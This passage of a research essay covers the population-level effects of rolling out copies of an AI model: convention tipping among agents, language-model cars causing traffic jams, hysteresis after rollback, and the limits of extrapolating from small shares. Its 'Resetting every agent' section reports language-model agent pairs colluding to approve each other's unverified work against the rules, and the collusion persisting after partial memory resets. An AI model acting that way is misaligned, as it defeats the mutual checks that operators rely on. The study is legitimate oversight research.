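A new model may also weaken a convention without replacing it. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) warn in *Indirect tipping* that adopting newly released models on platforms such as Moltbook could create new vulnerabilities. In the letter game, overturning Q required about one in five agents to be committed in a Claude 3.5 Sonnet population and one in 48 in a Llama 3 population, although the Llama 3 agents also had shorter memories. A fleet that moved from the first model to the second could keep using Q throughout the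 rollout while the number of hostile agents needed to overturn it fell to about a tenth.

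## Congestion and instability on shared roads

Most of the experiments above varied the number of starters or committed agents and kept the share of copies fixed. Traffic researchers have varied that share, from a few vehicles using one algorithm to every vehicle on the road. The share matters even if drivers don't imitate or agree with one another, because they all use the same road.

Human drivers can create jams without an outside cause. In 2008, the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive around a 230-metre circular track at about 30 km/h while keeping a safe distance. The track had no bottleneck, yet stop-and-go waves formed. When one car slows slightly, the driver behind may brake a little harder, and the disturbance can grow as it passes back from car to car.

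### Language models on a circular track

In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) rebuilt this track in simulation and let GLM-4-Flash, a small language model from the company Zhipu AI, control some of the 22 cars. Every half second, the model received its car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the trend over the past five seconds, then chose how much to speed up or slow down. Qi and Guan prompted it to drive steadily at roughly 30 km/h and told it that precision was not required. Safety code could override the model to prevent a collision. The remaining cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that calculates a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed.

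Each run lasted five minutes and began with evenly spaced cars. Qi and Guan counted a run as free-flowing if the average speed stayed above 7.88 metres per second, and as jammed if it was below 7.53. No run fell between the two.

| Language-model cars, out of 22 | Share | Jammed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 18% | 3 of 10 |
| 5 | 23% | 6 of 11 |
| 6 | 27% | 10 of 10 |

With eight or more language-model cars, stop-and-go waves appeared every time. Average speed alone would have given an operator no reason to stop at the lowest share, because traffic with two language-model cars moved slightly faster than the 7.81 metres per second of a ring with none. With 22, it moved at 5.44 metres per second, 30% slower than with none. The standard deviation of speed was more informative, rising from almost zero to 0.15 metres per second with two language-model cars. The split results at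 four and five cars could also serve as a warning.

### From small speed changes to a jam

Qi and Guan logged the model's reasoning at every step. The model consistently considered gaps and speeds but often made opposite choices in similar situations. Ten seconds into one run, three cars had gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres and were moving at about the same speed. The model slowed two of them by 0.1 metres per second and sped up the third, which had the smallest gap, by 0.5 metres per second.

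In the proposed mechanism, such differences make the cars' speeds drift apart, so some gaps shrink. In one run, a gap fell from 5.83 to 4.35 metres in about five seconds. The car behind then braked hard, and the braking travelled backwards as a wave. The model chooses new speeds every half second, so it keeps creating new disturbances.

To test other explanations, Qi and Guan replaced the language model in all 22 cars with several alternatives. They also lowered its sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, from the usual 0.6 to 0.1.

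| Cars on the ring | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Language model, usual temperature | 2.12 |
| Language model, temperature 0.1 | 1.97 |
| Standard cars with noise that persists for a short time | 0.37 |
| Standard cars with independent noise at every step | 0.16 |
| A different car-following formula with delayed reactions, worst run | 0.035 |
| Standard cars with half-second delays | under 0.001 |
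| Standard cars with varied driving styles | under 0.001 |

Ordinary noise, slow reactions and fixed differences between drivers did not reproduce the waves at the levels tested. The cause is only partly established. Qi and Guan never forced all the language-model cars to share one target speed, which would show whether the waves depend on the cars choosing different speeds. They also did not measure how strongly these cars amplify a passing wave, so they explain how a jam starts better than why it lasts.

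The result also depends on the choice of standard cars. These cars never jam by themselves at this density, whereas Sugiyama's human drivers did. The critical share of 23% therefore applies to language-model cars mixed with unusually stable traffic. Among human drivers on the same track, waves could appear without any language-model cars.

### A critical share that depends on traffic density

Qi and Guan repeated the experiment with fewer cars on the same track. In the next table, the spare gap is the distance between evenly spaced cars minus a standard car's target gap of 3 metres at full speed.

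| Vehicles per km | Cars on the ring | Spare gap | Language-model cars at the transition | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43.5 | 10 | 15.5 m | no transition | none |
| 60.9 | 14 | 8.9 m | 11 | 0.79 |
| 78.3 | 18 | 5.3 m | 9 | 0.50 |
| 95.7 | 22 | 3.0 m | 5 | 0.23 |

At the lowest density, traffic flowed freely even when the model drove every car. As the road filled, fewer language-model cars were enough to cause a jam. Qi and Guan express this as

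p_c ≈ Δs / (σ τ n),

where Δs is the spare gap, σ is the typical speed drift of a language-model car (about 0.06 metres per second), τ is the time over which drifts add up, and n is the number of cars. Multiplying both sides by n shows that the number of language-model cars needed is proportional to the spare gap.

Setting τ to 9.9 seconds makes the formula match the result for 22 cars. It then correctly predicts nine language-model cars for the ring of 18. For the ring of 14 it predicts 15, more than the ring holds, although jams appeared with 11. The formula is therefore right that it takes more language-model cars to cause jams when the ring holds fewer cars, but it is too crude to set a safe limit. The measurements are also rough, placing the transition between shares of 0.64 and 0.79 on the ring of 14 and between 0.33 and 0.50 on the ring of 18.

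The 23% threshold should not be applied to a city. All these figures come from one small model with one Chinese-language prompt and few runs. If the true chance of a jam with two language-model cars were 30%, three runs would still all flow freely about a third of the time. Some runs that flowed freely for five minutes might have jammed later. At a 27% share, none of three runs fully jammed on a ring twice as long with the same density, while all ten did on the original ring.

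### One car that calms the others

Algorithm-controlled vehicles can also make traffic smoother. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put 21 or 22 real cars on a 260-metre ring and told the drivers to close any gap ahead of them. Stop-and-go waves formed in every trial. The researchers then had a computer control one car, which held a steady speed close to the traffic's average and slowed down only when safety required.

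At a set speed of 7.5 metres per second, the standard deviation of speed across all the cars fell by 81%, fuel consumption fell by 42.5%, and the number of cars passing per hour rose by 14%. A wave returned when the researchers raised the set speed to 8.0, slightly faster than the traffic could flow, and waves also returned after they switched the controller off. In another trial, a trained human who tried to hold a steady speed halved the variation, so the benefit came from the driving style and did not require a computer.

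Most of the improvement thus appeared at a share of about 5%. Multiplying it by 20 to estimate the effect at a 100% share would be meaningless, since variation cannot fall by more than 100%. A small rollout of such a controller would show the benefit immediately but provide little evidence of what more copies would add.

Each of these results comes from a single short trial, but there is also evidence from an open road. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that one automated vehicle in one of four motorway lanes near Nashville reduced the oscillations in traffic.

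How many human drivers can one such car calm? In *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?* (2024), Bahavarnia and Taha treat each car as passing on the speed fluctuations of the car ahead, either enlarged or reduced. If one automated car can cancel the amplification of at most J human drivers, the smallest share that keeps traffic stable is

p_c = 1/(J + 1).

If one controlled car can stabilise up to J others, J = 20 corresponds to one controlled car in 21, or 4.8%. Earlier theory assumed the controller could react as strongly as necessary, so one car could stabilise any number of others. Bahavarnia and Taha show that J is finite once the controller has realistic limits. A car that can stabilise 20 others may therefore fail to stabilise 200.

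### Navigation services in three Italian cities

Algorithms that choose routes affect traffic on a larger scale. *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulates the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, using real road maps and trips estimated from GPS records. It takes routes from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom, and raises the share of drivers who follow them from 0 to 100% in steps of 10%. The other drivers take roughly the fastest route, with random errors. The simulation is run ten times at each step, with a different random set of drivers using the service each time.

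In light traffic, carbon dioxide emissions mostly fell in a nearly straight line as adoption grew. Full adoption cut them by 2 to 5% in Florence and by 7 to 11% in Milan. In Rome, changes ranged from a 3.7% fall to a 2.4% rise, depending on the service.

In heavy traffic, emissions in all three cities fell at first as adoption of the navigation services rose, but the reductions often shrank at higher adoption. In Florence, the reductions peaked at 70 to 80% adoption. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services kept lowering emissions up to full adoption, where the reduction was 19 to 22%, while Bing Maps and Mapbox did best at 60 to 70% adoption. In Rome, emissions with four of the services ended up higher than with no adoption.

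| Service in Rome, heavy traffic | Adoption with the lowest emissions | Change in emissions at full adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Maps | 20% | +9.1% |
| Mapbox | 40% | +4.6% |
| Google Maps | 40% | +2.2% |
| TomTom Fastest | 40% | +0.5% |

Navigation services tend to suggest similar routes for similar requests, so higher adoption concentrates traffic on fewer roads. In Rome, full adoption cut the number of road segments in use by 10 to 14%. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that emissions rose there because the services sent more cars onto major roads that were already busy. In Florence, the services sent cars onto a main road that had spare capacity.

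Combining several services produced similar results. This is unsurprising because their routes overlapped by 76% on average, so different products can act like copies of one another.

### A sign reversal is not a phase transition

In Rome, the effect of a small share had the opposite sign from the total effect. This *sign reversal* is easy to confuse with a *phase transition*, an abrupt change in the collective state of a system, such as water freezing. The sign can change without an abrupt change in the system, as a simple invented example shows.

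Suppose drivers can choose between a long road that always takes 30 minutes and a short road that takes 10 + 20x minutes, where x is the fraction of all drivers who take it. Without an app, 30% of drivers take the short road. The app sends all its users to the short road, which never takes more than 30 minutes.

| Share with the app | App users | Other drivers | Average of all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
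| 0% | – | 25.8 min | 25.8 min |
| 5% | 16.7 min | 26.0 min | 25.5 min |
| 20% | 18.8 min | 26.6 min | 25.1 min |
| 50% | 23.0 min | 27.9 min | 25.5 min |
| 80% | 27.2 min | 29.2 min | 27.6 min |
| 100% | 30.0 min | – | 30.0 min |

Full adoption adds more than four minutes to the average trip, whereas multiplying the gain at a 5% share by 20 predicts a saving of about five. Comparing app users with other drivers is even more misleading, because app users are faster at every share where both groups exist. At 80%, they arrive two minutes before other drivers, even though the average trip takes longer than it did before the app.

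The average follows a smooth parabola, with one outcome for each adoption rate and no threshold. Exact measurements at 0, 10 and 20% adoption would be enough to calculate the 30-minute average at full adoption. Cornacchia and colleagues also found a gradual turn, and their ten runs at each adoption rate barely differed. On Qi and Guan's ring, by contrast, runs with the same number of language-model cars ended in one of two distinct states.

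For someone planning a rollout, a sign reversal can still be a worse problem than a threshold, because early results can show a benefit and give the planner a reason to speed up. Results from below a threshold may show no effect.

### When rerouting keeps helping

The benefits of rerouting do not always reverse as adoption rises, even in congested cities. In *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022), Chan, Kuncheria and Macfarlane modelled a day of 19 million trips in the San Francisco Bay Area. They raised the share of trips that could change route in response to current congestion from 0 to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. Total delay kept falling as the share rose to 100%, although the improvement slowed after about 70%. Trips that changed route took 35 minutes on average at full adoption, compared with 51 minutes without rerouting.

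Early increases in adoption accounted for a disproportionate share of the route changes. At 10% adoption, about 130,000 trips changed route, more than a third of the 374,000 that did so at full adoption. Once some drivers have left a congested road, others have less reason to leave it.

Two differences in design probably explain much of the contrast with Rome. Cornacchia and colleagues used routes based on typical traffic, so their drivers could not avoid the congestion that the recommendations created. Chan and colleagues updated routes during the trip, which moved cars from busy main roads onto quieter local ones. Drivers without the service also behaved differently. In the Italian simulations they already spread out somewhat, while in the Bay Area they took the route that would be fastest on empty roads, however congested it was, which left an algorithm more room to improve on their choices.

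The two studies also emphasised different outcomes. In the Bay Area, total fuel consumption fell by only 0.4%, so a study that measured only fuel would have found almost no benefit. Rerouting reduced total delay but created new congestion on 110 kilometres of local roads during the morning peak, and people living there might not see the change as an improvement.

### How much slack the shared resource has

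The main reason for these different curves appears to be slack, the spare capacity in the places where copies add load. A model by Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, makes the connection explicit. Drivers choose between two routes, and app users take the faster one. If it is still faster when full, it reaches capacity once the share of app users is

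p_c = (F − D r)/(D(1 − r)),

where F is the capacity of the faster route, D is the total traffic, and r is the fraction of other drivers who choose that route anyway. The numerator is the route's spare capacity before anyone uses the app.

Suppose the faster route can carry 3,000 cars an hour and half of the other drivers choose it. The critical share is then 50% if total traffic is 4,000 cars an hour, and 20% if it is 5,000. Above that share, a queue builds up at the entrance even though the other route still has room. Toso and colleagues proved that traffic on the two routes always settles into the same state for a given share, so the critical share marks a sharp bend in the response curve, not a jump between two stable states.

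Slack explains why Qi and Guan's threshold fell as gaps shrank, and why navigation services helped more consistently in light traffic. It also means that an operator can cross a threshold without adding any copies of the model, if traffic becomes denser. For example, with language models driving about 60% of the cars, Qi and Guan's ring would probably flow freely at 61 vehicles per kilometre and jam at 78.

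The outcome depends on whether copies use the spare capacity, as well as on how much there is in total. The Bay Area's motorways were crowded, but rerouted drivers found room on local roads. Cornacchia and colleagues used an artificial street grid to test the role of location. When all cars travelled between the same two points, emissions kept falling as adoption rose. Adding a second stream of traffic that crossed the first made the gains level off, because both streams needed the same central junctions.

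Whether a curve bends or jumps depends on how the system reacts when slack runs out, not only on how much slack there is. Extra cars on a busy route usually slow everyone gradually, but hard braking in a tight line of cars can set off more hard braking.

The same reasoning applies to software agents that share a server. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and one server handles them in turn. The average response time is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the fraction of time the server is busy. The table shows how much response times increase if each copy of the AI model sends twice as many requests as an older agent.

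| Server busy before the rollout | 5% share | 20% share | 50% share | 100% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 1% | 5% | 14% | 33% |
| 45% of the time | 4% | 20% | 69% | 450% |
| 55% of the time | 7% | 32% | 157% | overload above an 82% share |

The copies behave identically in all three cases. The response curve is close to a straight line when the server is mostly idle, but when the server is busier, the curve climbs steeply or has no stable value at full deployment. If an operator runs the early stages of a rollout at night and the later ones during working hours, the early measurements will come from a different curve than the later ones.

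## Why lowering the share may not restore the old behaviour

When a rollout goes wrong, the operator usually does a *rollback*, returning to the previous stage or withdrawing the new version altogether. This works if the outcome depends only on the current share of copies, as it does for many of the effects described so far. Prices fall again as all-copy markets become rarer, and the giant cluster shrinks as copies leave.

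A population with two stable states may take up a behaviour when the share reaches a certain level and keep it until the share falls far below that level. The difference between the two levels is called *hysteresis*.

### One population on the way up and down

The mean-field model of mixed populations, which gave the tipping shares for copies with different leanings, can show how this happens. In that calculation, older agents had no leaning. Suppose instead that they lean towards the old convention with strength g, while copies lean towards the new one with strength h. The balance m between the new convention (1) and the old one (−1) then satisfies

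m = p tanh[β(m + h)] + (1 − p) tanh[β(m − g)].

The table shows one population with β = 2, h = 0.6 and g = 0.3. The operator raises the share from 5% to 100% and then lowers it again, waiting at each stage until the population settles.

| Share of copies | Use of the new convention, share rising | Use of the new convention, share falling |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 3% | 3% |
| 20% | 5% | 91% |
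| 30% | 10% | 93% |
| 50% | 96% | 96% |
| 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

At small shares, the equation has a stable solution near −1. This solution disappears at a share of about 40%, and the population moves to the one near 1. When the share is then lowered, older agents see almost everyone using the new convention, and their tendency to follow the majority outweighs their own leaning. The solution near 1 therefore remains until the share drops to about 11%. Between 11% and 40%, both states are possible, and the population's history determines which one it is in.

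The lower threshold depends heavily on the older agents. If g is 0.2 instead of 0.3, the new convention takes over at a 36% share and remains even after the last copy is gone. Chance would eventually return a finite population to the old convention, but this could take an extremely long time in a large population.

Suppose an operator expands the rollout in the table from 20% to 50% and sees the new convention take over. If the operator goes back to 20%, where everything looked normal a week earlier, 91% of choices still follow the new convention. The operator might conclude that the new model was not responsible, since withdrawing more than half of the copies made so little difference.

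Comparing canary and control would also be misleading. When the share is 20% on the way up, copies use the new convention 24% of the time and other agents 1% of the time, a gap of 23 percentage points. When the share is 20% on the way down, the figures are nearly 100% and 89%, so the gap has halved even though the behaviour is now almost universal.

### Failures that outlast their cause

Software engineers call a similar problem a *metastable failure*, in which the effects of a temporary fault persist after the fault is gone. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) reports that such failures are rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

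Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a service that runs normally at 10,000 requests per second but starts crashing at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because the few servers still working have to handle all of it. If only a tenth of the servers are working, the load must fall to about 1,000 to stop the crashes.

Retries can have the same effect. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30. Clients repeated unanswered requests every four steps, so 20 long-waiting requests could use up the spare capacity. After a large surge, the backlog kept growing even though new requests had returned to their normal rate.

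This matters for the server in the previous section, which copies of the model overloaded when their share rose above 82%. Returning to 80% would let the server slowly clear its queue if there were no retries, but with retries the operator might have to go much lower. Changing the retry rule may work better than reducing the share. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that waiting longer before each successive retry eliminated the failure in their model.

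AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage at Amazon's cloud division that continued after engineers had repaired the initial fault. A fault in address records cut off a database service one night in October 2025, and engineers had restored the records by 2:25 a.m. By then, the system that launches virtual servers had lost its registrations with many physical machines. Renewing the registrations took so long that they expired before the work was complete, which created more work. The engineers had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming requests and began restarting parts of the system, and by 5:28 a.m. the system had renewed every registration. The virtual server service did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m.

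### Groups that conformity traps

A group of language models can stay in a new state even if its members have no memory of how it got there. De Marzo and colleagues gave their agents no memory of earlier steps. In one test, a group of 50 agents chose between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, and the researchers added 35 stubborn (committed) agents that supported the second view. The group moved to that view and kept it after the stubborn agents left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only temporarily.

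The first group got stuck in a state it would not have reached from an even split, because each agent kept following the majority it saw. A rollback could fail in the same way, because the older agents that replace the copies would also see that majority.

De Marzo and colleagues estimated how common such traps are by fitting β and h for 100 opinion pairs. Groups running Gemma 3 27B could become trapped on more than 60% of the pairs, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini. In three model families, the larger model tended to follow the majority more strongly, which makes traps more likely. Agents followed the majority under all five prompt wordings the researchers tried, but changing the wording could move a pair into or out of the trapped region.

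The researchers also traced a full hysteresis loop with Gemma. They started with 30 stubborn agents on one side, reduced the number to zero, raised it to 30 on the other side, and then reversed the process. At most levels they made only 75 updates, or about 1.5 per ordinary agent, so the group may not have had time to settle, and the loop may look wider than it is. However, across models and opinion pairs, the observed tipping points were close to the theory's predictions, which assume unlimited time.

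### When returning is harder than leaving

Restoring an old convention can take far more or far less effort than overturning it did. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint and colleagues calculated the critical mass for every ordered pair of eight emotion words, such as "joy" and "sadness", in four open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4, Llama-3.2-3B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1). They again used stored policies, this time for memories of up to three meetings, with mean-field equations for a very large population. They counted a convention as overturned once ordinary agents chose the other word at least 98% of the time.

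In the DeepSeek population, 3% committed agents were enough to replace "sadness" with "joy", but the reverse change took more than 63%. Other pairs were more balanced. Replacing "joy" with "anger" took 21%, and the reverse took 29%.

If the copies in a rollout acted like the 3%, withdrawing them would remove the pressure that caused the change but would not bring "sadness" back, because "joy" could persist even when more than half the population opposed it. To restore "sadness", the operator would need a majority of the agents to push for it.

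Some conventions cannot be restored. The DeepSeek population switched from "trust" to "anticipation" without any committed agents, and no committed group of any size could reverse the change. The Llama population could not maintain a stable consensus on either word.

Changing conventions through an intermediate one may also take fewer committed agents than changing directly, so a high threshold for direct change does not guarantee that a convention is secure. However, fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate convention required fewer committed agents in total than the direct change.

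Withdrawing agents partway through a change could also leave a population with a convention that neither the operator nor the new model favoured. When three conventions were available and the committed group left early, the third convention took over in 3 to 13% of cases.

These results come from populations in which every agent ran the same model and all the conventions gave equal rewards. A real rollback also changes the mix of models, which could make the old convention easier or harder to restore.

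### Records that copies leave behind

Copies can also have lasting effects through what they write down. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers a data-cleaning tool with a preferred date format. The preference stays in a shared registry, and a second agent later produces incorrect results because of it. Standard logs show only a successful tool call, so an operator may not connect the error to the first agent.

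Conversation records can also carry an agent's influence. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) traces how toxic content from one agent affects others that read the transcript, and how its framing can survive in a summary. Editing the model's parameters does not remove the transcript or the summary. Replacing a copy with an older agent presumably would not remove them either, if the older agent inherits the copy's files.

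Leftover records can affect behaviour after a rollback even if the population doesn't have two stable states. At a 1% share, a single copy of the model can leave a wrong file. The damage may fade as agents overwrite or forget the file, whereas a self-sustaining convention lasts because agents keep renewing it. Watching the behaviour for some time after a rollback can therefore help distinguish the two, although a slow decline may look like no decline at first.

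### Resetting every agent

One objection is that software agents, unlike people, can be reset. An operator could erase every memory or replace the whole fleet at once.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested several kinds of reset on pairs of agents that checked each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the log never fitted into the 200-character messages they could exchange. Agents earned points for correct verdicts, so approving usually earned more than rejecting. Most pairs rejected each other's work at first and later approved it in violation of the rule.

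For each model, Cahyono saved 15 histories in which a pair of agents had just approved each other's work twice, then continued each history under different conditions. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents approved.

| Change to the pair | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop the reward without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
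| Stop the reward and tell the agents | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Stop the reward and delete private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Stop the reward and delete reasons for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Stop the reward and delete past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Stop the reward and erase one agent's memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stop the reward and erase both memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A complete reset worked in every case, but deleting one part of the memory usually did not. Erasing one agent's memory stopped mutual approval, but the other agent still approved unverified work in 56 to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, mutual approval often returned. When a fresh agent running a different model replaced one member of the pair, it returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

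Even a complete reset helps only if the original cause has gone. When both agents' memories were erased but the reward stayed in place, all 15 DeepSeek pairs returned to mutual approval within five episodes. Fixing the cause worked better, even with memories intact. Once complete logs could fit into the messages, agents accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. But Cahyono already knew the cause, having built it into the task, and an operator would have to find it first.

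The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' trapped group had no memories, so erasing memories would not have helped. The state persisted in the opinions that agents could see. To free the group, an operator would have to change those opinions in enough agents at the same time.

In the mean-field model, the effect of a reset depends on how many agents are reset at once. Suppose all the copies are gone, the remaining agents have a leaning of 0.2 towards the old convention, and 94% of choices still follow the new one. Resetting 20% of the agents to the old convention lowers that figure to 75%, but it then climbs back to 94%. Five such batches, with a pause after each, would reset every agent without changing the outcome. Resetting 25% at once pushes the population past the boundary between the two states, and it then returns to the old convention on its own. If the reset agents choose at random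 rather than following the old convention, the operator has to reset just over half of the population at once.

Committing some agents to the old convention may be an easier way to restore it. In the same example, 4% of the agents would be enough, compared with the 16% calculated earlier for agents with no leaning. For a pair like "joy" and "sadness" in Flint and colleagues' DeepSeek population, however, a full reset could be easier than finding a committed majority.

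A full reset may also delete customers' preferences and unfinished work, because these may be stored in the same memories that sustain a bad convention, and deleting only the harmful parts is difficult. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an agent's influence can spread through messages to agents with other owners, whose memories the operator may have no right to erase. Replacing the whole fleet at once also gives up the protection of a staged rollout.

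## Extrapolating from small shares to full deployment

Withdrawing copies may not undo a change, so an operator has good reason to predict the total effect of full deployment, F(1) − F(0). The data for this prediction come from shares of perhaps 5 or 10%.

### Comparing copies with other agents

When agents interfere with each other, comparing canary with control can miss most of the total effect, as in the earlier example where the gap was 2 points and the total effect 32. The comparison can also overstate the effect. Bright, Delarue and Lobel (2022) describe a ride-hailing company that offers a discount to some of its passengers in *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices*. Those passengers book more rides, which leaves fewer cars for everyone else, so the gap between the groups includes rides that moved from one group to the other. If everyone had the discount, they would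 all compete for the same cars and much of the apparent gain would vanish. Bright and colleagues proved that in large markets of this kind the comparison systematically overestimates the total effect, provided that the discount shifts demand in the same direction for every type of passenger.

According to *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021), virtually all real-world experiments on computer networks measure the gap between treatment and control at one share, and the experimenters then interpret that gap as the total effect of full deployment.

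### Fitting a polynomial to the rollout

Cortez and colleagues avoid the comparison. They use only the population average at each stage of a rollout, so they do not need to know who deals with whom. Their method has four steps:

1. Write each agent's outcome as a sum of contributions from sets of copies: Yᵢ(z) = Σ c(i, S) Π zⱼ. The sum runs over sets S of agents that can affect agent i, including i itself. The product over the members of S equals 1 if all of them are copies and 0 otherwise, so c(i, S) is what the set adds when it consists entirely of copies.
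2. Assume that sets with more than b members add nothing. If a social platform tests a chat room for up to five people, for example, b might be 5.
3. Average over the random choice of copies. A set of s agents consists entirely of copies with probability p^s, so F(p) is a polynomial of degree b at most.
4. Measure the average before the rollout and at b further stages. These b + 1 points determine the polynomial, which then gives F(1).

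Agents can differ in their partners and in how they react, since the polynomial's coefficients absorb all of that.

With b = 2 and measurements at 0, 5 and 10%, the result is

F(1) = 171 F(0) − 360 F(0.05) + 190 F(0.10).

Suppose a fleet fails on 1% of its tasks without any copies, and the failure rate rises with the square of the share until it reaches 33% at full deployment. The three measurements are then 1.00%, 1.08% and 1.32%, and the formula gives 171 − 388.8 + 250.8 = 33%. A straight line through the values at 0 and 10% would give 4.2%.

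Cortez and colleagues tested the method on simulated networks in which a few agents had far more partners than the rest. The method's estimates centred on the true total effect, while comparisons of treated with untreated agents stayed biased no matter how large the population was. But the simulations had no measurement noise, and the researchers knew the right value of b.

### How measurement errors grow

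The weights 171, −360 and 190 are large and differ in sign, so the formula subtracts large numbers to get a small one. If the three measurements have independent errors of the same size, the prediction's error is √(171² + 360² + 190²), or about 440, times as large. An error of 0.1 percentage points in each measurement becomes an error of about 44 points in the prediction. If the measurement at 5% had been 1.18% instead of 1.08%, the predicted failure rate at full deployment would be −3%.

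Cortez and colleagues derived a general bound. Up to a constant factor, the variance of the estimated total effect is at most

[(b²d²Y² + bσ²)/n] × Δ^(−2b),

where n is the number of agents, d is the largest number of agents that any one agent affects or is affected by, Y is the largest possible size of an agent's outcome, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Δ is the smallest gap between consecutive shares. With evenly spaced stages up to a share p, Δ equals p/b, so the last factor is (b/p)^(2b). For b = 2 and a final share of 10%, this is 160,000. Its square root is 400, close to the 440 in the example.

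The table shows how many times larger the error becomes when the stages are evenly spaced.

| Degree b | Last stage at 10% | Last stage at 20% | Last stage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 440 | 99 | 10 |
| 3 | 17,000 | 1,800 | 62 |
| 5 | 32 million | 750,000 | 2,700 |

Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues call the variance of the extrapolation prohibitively high for polynomials of degree above 1, especially at small shares, and propose concentrating the copies in part of the population. Adding stages reduces the error much less than raising the final share does. Fitting a quadratic to all six measurements in LinkedIn's schedule, from 0 to 20%, and extrapolating to full deployment still multiplies errors by 88, compared with 99 for three evenly spaced measurements over the same range.

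More data would help, but in the example with 33% failures, a standard error of 1 point at full deployment requires about 21 million tasks at each of the three stages, even if tasks fail independently. Part of the variance comes from which agents happened to receive the new model, and only a larger fleet reduces that part. Ordinary changes in working conditions also affect the prediction. If an easy day's work lowered the failure rate at the 5% stage by 0.1 points, the prediction would rise by 36 points, no matter how many tasks the operator had counted.

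The operator also has to choose b. A high value magnifies noise, and a low one leaves out interactions among larger groups. Cortez and colleagues recommend erring on the low side. That is sensible for limiting noise, but the omitted interactions may be the ones that matter most to an operator worried about rare collective failures.

Loomba and Eckles (2026), in *Off-policy causal estimation in networks*, calculated how much such an omission matters. When data from a share p serve to predict the outcome at a share q, an omitted interaction among r agents enters the error multiplied by

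[|q − p| / √(p(1 − p))]^r.

With five agents and data from a 5% share, the multiplier is about 0.0006 for predicting the outcome at a 10% share and about 1,600 for predicting it at 100%. The same simplified model can therefore be good enough for deciding whether to expand to 10% but useless for deciding whether to move to full deployment.

### Two curves that agree up to 10%

Extrapolation can fail even without noise. Suppose one fleet fails on 1% of its tasks, whatever share of the fleet is made up of copies of the model. A second fleet fails on 1% when copies make up less than 23% of it, and on 33% above that. The 23% threshold is the share at which Qi and Guan's ring of 22 cars began to jam. At shares of 0, 5 and 10%, both fleets fail on exactly 1% of tasks, so the quadratic fitted to those points predicts 1% at full deployment for both, although the second fleet would fail on 33%.

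This prediction is right for the fleet with the flat curve but 32 percentage points too low for the fleet whose curve jumps. Collecting more data only narrows the margin of error around the same 1%, so it doesn't correct the prediction for the second fleet.

Any formula that uses only these averages gives the same answer for both fleets, so it must be wrong by at least 16 points for one of them. *Can We Validate Counterfactual Estimations in the Presence of General Network Interference?* (2025) states the general result that estimating causal effects is impossible without restrictions on how agents affect each other, because the data do not determine the answer.

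Cortez and colleagues acknowledge that their low-degree assumption "will not generally admit threshold models". Even the earlier rule, in which an agent reacts once 5 of its 10 contacts are copies, has degree 10 and would need 11 measurements. If a behaviour spreads along chains, an agent's outcome may depend on every other agent, and the degree can be as high as the number of agents in the fleet.

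Cortez and colleagues defend low-degree polynomials by arguing that a population-wide average plausibly changes smoothly and simply as the share grows. This is reasonable when agents react at different shares and largely independently, but it fails when they react to each other, because the whole population can then change its behaviour at once.

Loomba and Eckles point out that if chance assigns each agent's version independently, F(p) in a finite fleet is always a polynomial, so two different curves cannot coincide exactly over a whole range of shares. In a fleet of 1,000, for example, an intended share of 10% could by luck produce 230 copies and trigger the jump. But the probability is less than 1 in 10³¹, so no experiment could detect the difference.

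Extrapolation can fail even when a threshold leaves a measurable trace at small shares, as many do. In the cascade model whose personal thresholds had a standard deviation of 15 points, 0.51% of the fleet is active at a 10% share of copies and 1.11% at a 20% share. A quadratic through zero and these two values, which contain no measurement error, predicts that 9% of the fleet will be active at full deployment. Nearly all of it will be, because the active fraction jumps when the share reaches 63%.

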